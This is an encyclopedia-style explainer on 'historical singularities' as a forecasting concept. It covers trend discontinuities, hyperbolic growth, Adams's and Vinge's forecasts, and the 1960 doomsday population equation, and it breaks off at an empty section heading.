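# Historical singularities: discontinuity in history and technology as a forecasting concept

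## Kinds of break in a historical trend

A historical singularity is a transition, past or future, after which human life follows markedly different patterns. Writers have applied the idea to the start of farming, the industrial revolution and a predicted technological singularity, usually one brought about by greater-than-human intelligence. Such transitions matter to forecasters because most long-range forecasts, such as those of world population or output in thirty years, extend the trend of past decades. This works until the trend breaks, so forecasters need to know what kinds of break occur and how often. Such a break is called a discontinuity, meaning a change in a stated measure that is much larger or faster than its earlier trend would suggest.

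Forecasting methods that discard old data are protected from old breaks but more exposed to recent ones. *SynForecast* (2026) tested this on artificial data, using panels of 300 monthly series, each 144 observations long, and a second version of each panel in which every series shifted by three times its typical spread from a chosen month onward. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions. A simple rule that repeats the latest season's values lost accuracy only when the shift fell within that season. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any shift six or more months back. A neural network that used only the latest 18 observations was barely affected by older shifts but did badly when the shift fell within those observations.

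The relation between a forecast's inputs and its target can drift gradually or change repeatedly, though *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) describes discrete shifts as arguably the most common case in practice. Errors can also grow without any shift, because the data have become noisier. One standard check, from the economists Giacomini and Rossi, compares a model's average error on the data used to build it with its average error on later data. A bad result alone doesn't justify rejecting the model, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a review of the field, because a run of calm or turbulent years also changes the errors. Still, a record of stable forecasts makes a model safer to use. All of this requires many observations on each side of a break, and the history of civilisation, unlike a monthly sales series, doesn't provide them.

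### Five shapes

In a level jump, a measure moves ahead of its trend in a single step. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a review of historical technology records by AI Impacts, a research group interested in the future of AI, estimates that nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. The size of a jump in years is the time the gain would have taken at the old rate, minus the time it actually took. For example, if a measure had been rising by two a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

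In a growth break, the growth rate changes but the measure itself does not jump. According to AI Impacts, book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. A single event can produce both a jump and a change in growth rate. A superconductor discovered in 1987 had a maximum working temperature 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the record then began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

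Hyperbolic growth can lead to a singularity without a break in the trend. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the finite-time singularity. World population once looked hyperbolic enough that a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population in 2026. The same series is now an example of levelling off. David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. The usual formula for levelling off is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then slows towards a ceiling.

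The remaining kind of break is a reversal, or retrograde development, in which people lose something they had achieved. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic opened in 1858 and worked for about a month. After it failed, messages went by ship again for the next eight years.

### A hundred years from the same start

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, though people often call any steep curve exponential. It resembles hyperbolic growth at first but later behaves very differently. For example, two quantities might both start at 100 and initially grow at 1% a year, compounded continuously. The exponential one keeps growing at that rate, so its value after t years is 100 × e^(0.01t). The hyperbolic one's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, from 1% at 100 to 2% at 200 and 4% at 400, so its value after t years is 100 / (1 − t/100).

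| Year | Exponential quantity | Hyperbolic quantity | Growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 111 | 111 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 165 | 200 | 2% |
| 75 | 212 | 400 | 4% |
| 87.5 | 240 | 800 | 8% |
| 100 | 272 | no value | no value |

After ten years the exponential and hyperbolic quantities agree to the nearest whole number, but by year 87.5 the hyperbolic one is more than three times the other. The exponential quantity doubles every 69 years. The hyperbolic one takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5, and because this series adds up to 100, infinitely many doublings fit into a century. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses the same kind of sum to explain a hypothetical explosion in computing speed. If machines design their own faster successors, and each design cycle takes half as long as the one before, starting at two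 years, the endless series is over in four years. Chalmers adds that physical limits would stop the process before then.

No real quantity can become infinite, and at year 101 the hyperbolic formula gives minus 10,000, but the formula can still be useful. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares it with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities. Physicists keep those theories and treat the singularity as the limit of where they apply. A good hyperbolic fit is therefore best read as a warning that the present pattern of growth must end before a certain date. It does not show whether a plateau, a collapse or some other kind of growth will follow.

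Sandberg also gives the condition that separates the two cases. Let a quantity X grow by g × X^φ per year, where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing stock speeds up further growth. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, growth is slower than that. If φ is above 1, even slightly, X reaches infinity in finite time. The table's hyperbolic column has φ = 2. With φ = 1.1 and the same initial 1%, X reaches infinity in year 1,000 instead of year 100. A narrow range of growth patterns between these cases is superexponential (the percentage growth rate keeps rising) but never diverges. For example, a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, has a finite value at every date.

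The logistic curve is just as hard to recognise early. With the same start, the same initial growth of 1% and a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches about 162, 204 and 227 after 50, 75 and 87.5 years, compared with 165, 212 and 240 for the exponential. Errors of 5% in the data would hide the difference for some eighty years. The yearly gains keep rising until about year 198, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Someone fitting curves to the first few decades of such a series could defend any of the three shapes, although one leads to a plateau, one to steady growth and one to infinity.

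### Measure, time scale and earlier trend

Whether something counts as a discontinuity depends first on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight measures on which a new cotton gin might bring progress, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. A machine can improve much more on one measure than on another. For Eli Whitney's gin of 1793, the group estimated a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds ginned per person per day, but doubted that there was a large discontinuity in cost. Someone who looks hard enough can always find a measure that shows a jump. The group gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from a particular shop to a researcher's street, over the period when the household discovered that this shop was cheapest.

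Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four measures of what AI models can do. On three of them, models trained to reason at length before answering showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed. That measure had only about a year of data from before the change, so any break might not have shown up.

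The shape of a trend also depends on the units used to measure it. Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially depends on the scale chosen for intelligence. Hyperbolic growth still diverges on a logarithmic scale, but the reciprocal of the hyperbolic quantity in the table falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year 100. Similarly, the speed of a journey would go to infinity if its duration fell steadily to zero. The choice of scale hardly matters for population, because people are naturally counted in whole numbers, but intelligence has no such natural unit.

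"Accelerating" can refer to absolute or relative growth. A rise from 100 to 200 and a later rise from 200 to 400 are the same relative growth, but the second is twice as large in absolute terms. As Thorstad observes, exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

Whether a trend appears to break can also depend on how much of the record is considered. The blog Cold Takes describes economic growth as fairly steady over the last few generations but greatly accelerated over the longer run of history, and both descriptions can be true of the same series. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in land speed records when it compared them with a single straight line. When it divided the same records into several shorter trends, it found four such jumps, the largest of 25 years.

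Whether a change counts as a discontinuity may depend most on which earlier trend it is compared with. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps that each amounted to more than ten years of expected progress, if the earlier trend is taken to be linear or exponential. If the trend is taken to be hyperbolic, there were none. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* similarly compares "discontinuous" progress with 10,000 years of world output, which already follow a hyperbolic trend that predicts acceleration.

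No formula determines which baseline is right. AI Impacts assumed linear or exponential trends unless the data very clearly had another shape, and moved to a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. It called a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from an established trend. These conventions are sensible, but another careful group could count differently. Nobody can test a claim that history is about to break if it has no stated measure, period or earlier trend, because any data would fit it.

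### Three questions in one word

People use the word "singularity" for three separate claims: that a curve diverges, that human life changes in kind, and that prediction fails. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use, including infinite progress, a shift to new forms of organisation, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Chalmers separates a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from a loose one, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences. He prefers a third sense, an intelligence explosion in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity.

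Whether a trend diverges depends on the formula used to describe it and how well that formula fits the data. Hardly anyone expects a quantity to actually become infinite, and Walsh notes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which stays finite at any given date.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in human history, a change in the kind of life people lead, whether it takes hours or decades. Such a turning point can occur without any change in the rate of progress. In one of the models that Sandberg reviews, human ability stays constant while machine ability rises in a straight line from far below. Life might be very different once machines pass the human level, even though their progress was no faster that year than in any other. Acceleration can also occur without a turning point.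 The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose view Eden discusses, accepts both accelerating change and the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but holds that on a cosmic scale this step would matter no more than earlier increases in complexity.

A trend's predictability is also separate from its smoothness. The essay *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* gives two examples. An S-curve is smooth but notoriously hard to extrapolate until there are data on both sides of its bend. A regular staircase is discontinuous at every step, yet a few steps are enough to predict the rest.

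Confident answers to the three questions can even contradict one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gave the example of someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person cannot also hold that the world after that arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

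## How the word singularity came to be used for history

The idea that history follows a curve towards a datable break is older than the name "singularity". Henry Adams, an American historian, calculated such dates in the first decade of the twentieth century. He wrote of "phases" and "critical points", but his forecasts already combined an accelerating curve, a change in kind and a future he could not describe.

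In 1904 Adams proposed a "law of acceleration", with coal as his measure of progress. By his rough count, the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He had no such figures for the centuries before 1800, and assumed a doubling every 25 or 50 years.

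Doubling every ten years is ordinary exponential growth, at a steady rate of about 7% a year, but Adams still expected a break. He wrote that another generation of such growth would require a new kind of social mind, and that thirty years would be enough to prove or disprove the theory.

### Adams's dates: 1921 or 2025

In an essay dated January 1909, Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry. After Adams died, his brother published the essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Ice turns to water and water to steam at critical points that depend on temperature and pressure, and Adams treated human thought as a substance that changes phase in the same way. Its religious phase, in which people explained nature by unseen powers, lasted from the beginnings of thought until about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes opened a mechanical phase. He took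 the dynamo and the discovery of radium as signs of an electric phase, and expected an "ethereal" phase to follow, named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists then believed filled space.

Adams assumed that the average movement of thought in each phase was the square of that in the phase before. He applied the rule in reverse to time, so that each phase lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last a little over 17 and end in 1917. The ethereal phase would last about four years more and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams also tried ending the mechanical phase in 2000. The three phases would then last 400, 20 and four and a half years, which gives a final date of about 2025.

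Adams was much less clear about what would happen then. Thought in the ethereal phase would be pure mathematics and metaphysics, a stage he said individuals often reach. It might remain stationary indefinitely, or, if people gained control of cosmic forces, the result might be as surprising as the change from water to vapour. Nobody can score a forecast for 2025 that allows for both stagnation and transformation. Machine intelligence plays no part in the forecast, and physicists soon gave up the idea of the ether.

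A worse problem with the arithmetic is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Nothing in the argument makes a year the right unit for the history of thought, and other units give very different dates from the same 300 years.

| Unit used for the 300 years | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
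| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

Adams's rule also does not lead to infinity. The phases shrink towards a length of one year, not towards zero as Chalmers's design cycles do. Repeated square roots of 300 are about 17, 4, 2, 1.4 and 1.2, so phases of about a year each would follow one another forever. Adams's series ends in 1921 only because he took the ethereal phase to be the last.

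Applying the rule backwards gives a religious phase of 90,000 years, close to the hundred thousand that Adams thought anthropologists would want for the age of human thought. Applying it once more gives an earlier phase of 8.1 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed.

Adams also compared human thought to the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun, swung round it within hours and flew back the way it had come. If thought had followed that path, he wrote, it had passed its closest point and its movement was "already retrograde", though the slowing would not become noticeable for another fifty years. He found the comparison inadequate because the comet sped up far too slowly. He estimated that society's power had grown a thousandfold in the nineteenth century. A forecaster could thus use the same three centuries of history to predict runaway acceleration or a reversal, depending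 on which physical process they chose as a model.

### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in the 1870s of "singular points", at which a tiny cause has a large effect. The use of "singularity" for a coming break in history, however, goes back to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a tribute by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam to his friend and fellow mathematician, who died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

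In this one sentence of a 49-page tribute, Ulam does not date the conversation or the singularity, say which of the two men chose the word, or name a particular technology as the cause. He writes only of an appearance, so neither man necessarily believed that the break would come. He also does not mention machine intelligence, although von Neumann spent much of his last years on the theory of computing and automata. Just before this sentence, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things.

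"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, for a point near which a function behaves more erratically than a hyperbolic curve does near its finite-time singularity. The function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, has one at z = 0. In any region around that point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. In this technical sense, the term would suit a future that no extrapolation can narrow down, but Ulam may equally have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

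A page later, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, this means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and a singularity is a point through which it cannot be extended. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events that led to the Second World War, and about its military course, were remarkably accurate. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but it did not.

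### Vinge adds superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its best-known meaning. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes him recalling in 2001 that he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his first use of the idea in print.

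In *Omni*, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", because the world beyond it would be far outside human understanding. The comparison merges the singularity at a black hole's centre with the event horizon, the boundary from which no light escapes. The event horizon hides the singularity from outside observers. In a 1995 interview, preserved in Elon University's collection of early predictions, Vinge gave unknowability as the reason for the name.

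Vinge was also describing a practical problem for novelists. He thought nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war in between set progress back enough to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge saw four possible routes to such intelligence: intelligent computers, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. In a 2003 comment on the essay, he still found the range of dates reasonable.

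The forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would match the human brain in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

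The date depends heavily on which estimate is used. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold and 66 years to grow ten-billionfold. Starting from 1992, the same trend gives 2012 or 2058. Vinge accepted that if the brain was that much more powerful, the singularity might never come. Hardware progress would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Vinge thus described in advance what would happen if his forecast failed, which Adams had not done.

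Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) required only that exponential growth in hardware last long enough for people to create their successors. His singularity is therefore a threshold on an exponential curve, and its date depends on where the threshold lies.

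Other writers soon loosened the meaning again. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story in which the singularity is the time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up. By 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* was using the word for the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as human intelligence, a lower threshold than Vinge's.

### Three ways to sort the meanings

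In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky divided the discussion into three schools. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, pairs each with a leading figure. The Accelerating Change school includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for a "law of accelerating returns". Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, which is too little because technological change feeds on itself. A stronger version adds that the change follows smooth curves, which make it predictable. Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that the future becomes unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist. The Intelligence Explosion school is associated with the mathematician I. J. Good, who described the idea in 1965.

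Vinge doesn't fit neatly into one school. His 1993 essay opens with the acceleration of technology, takes superhuman intelligence as the cause, quotes Good, and concludes that people will have to discard their models of the world. Sandberg notes that even this founding essay uses "singularity" in several senses. In 2010 he distinguished nine, and the last column of the table below gives the result of applying Vinge's test to each.

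| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What happens | Does it require superhuman intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds greater than human appear | Yes |
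| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | No |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation take over | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings instability, then a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-curve turns from speeding up to slowing down | No |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date | No |

Only two of the nine require what Vinge considered essential. Sandberg adds that any of these events might be local or global, on timescales from computer time to historical time. He finds three main groups, which largely match Yudkowsky's schools.

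Eden's 2016 formula requires acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together, rather than any one of them, which makes it much harder to meet. If each condition had a 60% chance and the three were independent, the chance of all three would be about 22%. They are probably not independent, but the combination can never be more likely than its least likely part. The formula also excludes every past transition, including the start of farming and the industrial revolution, because none of them involved superintelligence.

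### Whether one meaning implies another

Steady exponential growth has no singular point. If power doubles every ten years, as Adams supposed, observers in 1850 and 1890 see the same growth rate, and both can correctly say that the next decade will add as much as all earlier history combined. The point where the curve seems to bend sharply upwards on an ordinary graph depends on the scale of the axis. Because accelerating change in this sense cannot give a date for a singularity, Vinge had to add a threshold and Adams a sequence of phases.

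The inflexion point marks the end of acceleration, which is nearly the reverse of the usual forecast. It shows up only in the yearly gains, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start.

Adams gives an example of acceleration without a change in kind. He considered whether the shift from many gods to one, which he placed around the year 500, had been a change of phase, and concluded that it had concentrated and sped up religious thought without changing its direction. The nuclear war in Vinge's remark about novelists is an example of a change in kind that doesn't depend on acceleration. It would transform human life within days, whether technology had been speeding up, standing still or slowing down before it.

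Superhuman intelligence need not lead to an intelligence explosion either, because an explosion requires each generation of minds to be able to make a better one quickly. Biological improvement, one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, might proceed no faster than people have children. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from the strong kind. He thought speed alone might achieve little, since a dog's mind that ran for the equivalent of a thousand years might never reach a human insight.

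Some of Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity" do imply others. Progress that reaches infinity at a finite date must accelerate on the way, and a true intelligence explosion must produce superintelligence, but neither implication holds in reverse. Evidence of steep growth is therefore weak evidence for superhuman machines, and an argument that nothing can grow to infinity does not count against most of the nine meanings.

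### "The" singularity and the others

According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, people usually say "the" singularity. This suggests a unique event that still lies ahead, as in Vinge's essay. Adams, by contrast, thought that history had changed phase several times: when instinct gave way to thought, when religion gave way to mechanics, and perhaps again with electricity. He wrote that thought had seemed to touch the critical point in Athens, Alexandria and Constantinople, long before passing it around 1600.

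The meaning of "singularity" affects what evidence forecasters can use. If history has had several singularities, they can study how often these occurred, what preceded them and how long they took, although the answers depend on which events they count. If there is only one and it has not yet happened, they can only reason by analogy, as even Vinge did when he compared it to the rise of humankind among the animals.

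### "We are now in the singularity"

The word has become common among technology executives, who mostly use it for the present. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "near the singularity; unclear which side." His June essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, said that AI was past the event horizon and that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, had begun. The image suits his uncertainty because, according to general relativity, someone who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special while crossing the horizon, but it also makes the claim hard to test for people living through the change.

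In July 2026 Altman was more definite. "We are now in the singularity," he said, though he also called the transition part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. A steady exponential has no special moment, so these statements are compatible only if "singularity" means a period of rapid change. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, claimed the same month that the singularity had arrived. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, said the world had entered it on January 1, 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has said humanity is only "in the foothills" of it.

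Altman, Musk, Clark and Hassabis all help run companies that develop AI, so they have a commercial interest in how fast people think it is advancing. They also know the technology unusually well, and they might agree about its current abilities while disagreeing about whether the singularity has begun. If the word means accelerating change, the singularity could have begun decades ago. Under Eden's formula, they would need to show acceleration, a turning point and superintelligence together. The Collisons' exact date would be the easiest to check, if they named a measure that departed from its earlier trend in January 2026.

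## Population growth that pointed to infinity in 2026

In November 1960 three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960, *Doomsday*). When that day came, the population was a little over eight billion. According to TIME magazine, Heinz von Foerster didn't really believe it would become infinite and used the equation as an attention-getting warning. The case remains useful to forecasters because the equation fitted two millennia of data well, and researchers can now explain why it failed.

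### From a growth rate to a date

If each person has a fixed chance of having a child and a fixed chance of dying in any year, population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume instead that growth slows as a population becomes crowded and its members compete for food and space. The simplest version of this assumption gives the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because communication lets them form coalitions against natural hazards, so a large population may survive and reproduce better than a small one.

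They therefore assumed that the growth rate per person, a, rises with the population N:

a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. The population's yearly increase is the growth rate times the population:

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by the power of N and integrating gives:

k × N^(−1/k) = a₀ × (t₀ − t)

The left side shrinks as N grows. It reaches zero, which means an infinite N, at the date t₀. Solving for N gives the doomsday equation, in which population equals a constant divided by a power of the time left:

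N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

The growth rate at any date t is k / (t₀ − t). If k is close to 1, population grows by about 1% a year a century before t₀, 2% a year fifty years before and 10% a year ten years before. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until t₀.

To estimate the constants, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit gave a date of 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, an exponent k of 0.990 ± 0.009, and a K of 179 billion. The typical gap between formula and data was 7%. In Sandberg's notation the exponent φ is 1 + 1/k, or about 2.01, so growth was almost exactly hyperbolic with φ = 2.

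The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the exact day, November 13, was a joke. The physicist Victor Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday (Yakovenko, 2025).

In 1960, 66.87 years were left until the predicted infinity. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives about 2.8 billion people, close to the actual 3.0 billion. In 2023, 3.87 years were left, and the same calculation gives about 47 billion people, but the actual population was 8.06 billion.

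The formula also implies a growth rate of 26% a year in 2023. Women aged 15 to 49 make up about a quarter of the world's population, so growth would barely reach that rate even if all of them had a baby every year and nobody died. The formula therefore had to fail some years before 2026, however many children people chose to have.

### On schedule for thirty years

For three decades the forecast seemed to be coming true. The table compares the formula with the population figures in economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and with the World Bank's figure for 2023.

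| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% above |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.06 | 83% below |

*Papers on World Population*, a bibliography of the debate by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Both appeared in *Science*, which had published the original article.

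Anyone checking the growth rate could have seen the forecast failing by about 1980, even though the population total still seemed to fit it in 1990. Under the formula, average growth should have risen from 1.6% a year in the 1960s to 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, it fell from 2.0% to 1.9% to 1.8% over the same decades.

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) dates this break in growth to about 1966. The paper plots one divided by the growth rate against time. In hyperbolic growth, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. From the late eighteenth century, it stayed fairly close to a straight line that would have reached zero in 2026, but then it began to rise.

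They also found long stretches of earlier history that don't fit the hyperbolic pattern. Population stayed near 200 million for over 500 years around the time of the Roman Empire, and stalled again after the Black Death. They produced their 206 data points by smoothing and combining conflicting estimates, so the details before about 1800 depend partly on that procedure. The turn in the 1960s doesn't have this problem, because population figures after 1950 are much more precise.

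### More people, more ideas

Demographers criticised the 1960 equation for its strange forecast and for having no model behind it. People's ability to communicate and form coalitions loosely explains why larger populations should grow faster. Kremer gave a more exact explanation, in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to support more people.

Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas. Kremer therefore set the growth rate of technology equal to g × p, where p is the population and g is research productivity per person.

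Kremer linked technology back to population using Thomas Malthus's theory that population expands until it reaches the limit that available resources can support. Because land is fixed, each additional worker adds less output than the one before. When a better plough or crop raises incomes, population grows until crowding brings incomes back down. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, later tested this part of the theory by comparing countries before industrialisation. They found that better technology had led to larger populations, but not to significantly richer ones.

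In symbols, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and α is a number below 1 that reflects the crowding. Income per person is then A × p^(α − 1). For income to stay at the level where population neither grows nor shrinks, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α at two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people. Combining the two relationships gives:

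growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population itself, which is the doomsday equation with k equal to 1.

The model's prediction applies to the world as a whole, or to societies with no contact with one another. It doesn't imply that countries with more people should be richer or more inventive, because ideas cross borders. Kremer compares Belgium with the more populous Zaire and notes that Belgium can use inventions from everywhere.

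Kremer tested it first on world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points of extra growth, with a standard error of 0.03. If technology had advanced independently of population, the growth rate in each period should have been unrelated to the number of people alive. The fitted line also passed almost exactly through zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. If growth had kept rising with population along this line, the 1990 population of 5.33 billion would have reached infinity in about 36 years, which again gives 2026, though Kremer made no such forecast.

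The figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, but the result hardly changed when Kremer left them out. Random errors in the data would tend to hide the relationship between population size and growth, because underestimating the population at one date makes growth up to the next date look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. A bigger weakness is that the close fit depends heavily on the short, recent periods. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, population accounted for 62% of the variation in growth rates, down from 92%.

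A rising growth rate could also come from technology that accelerates its own growth, with population following. Kremer calculated that, under this explanation, the growth rate of technology would have to increase eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without such an increase.

As a second test, Kremer compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, later developed better technology and denser populations. This evidence is independent because it doesn't rely on the shape of a single curve of world population. But there are few such societies. A large landmass may also offer more plants and animals worth domesticating, so population might not be the only cause.

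### Falling birth rates break the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once, but in reality the rate of population growth has a limit. While technology improved slowly, population growth could offset the gains in income per person. As the number of people and ideas grew, technology began to improve faster than population could grow, and income per person rose.

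In poor societies, population growth generally increased with income, but beyond a certain level of income it fell as income rose. Kremer lists several reasons from earlier research: higher wages mean that parents give up more income for time spent raising children, education leads to smaller families, and women's time in particular becomes more valuable. Population growth therefore slows even though technology keeps improving. In this fuller model, the loop that produces hyperbolic growth also raises incomes enough to end it, without famine or environmental collapse.

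Von Foerster and colleagues thought technology would keep feeding everyone, so that people would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level. They calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to a little over two children, and suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one method.

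Average family size is now close to that target, although no worldwide control mechanism exists. Women have about one child fewer on average than in 1990, according to United Nations figures in Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). In August 2026 the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author estimated that world fertility had fallen to about 2.2 children per woman or lower. This may be below replacement level, the number needed for each generation to replace itself, for the first time in history, Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reported. Replacement level is about 2.1 in countries with low death rates and slightly different for the world as a whole. Fertility was still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, and none showed clear signs of a lasting recovery.

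Models of world output include the same feedback loop, and some forecasters expect AI to restore it by producing ideas without more births. It is still unclear how soon population growth itself will end.

### A peak in 2030, or decades later

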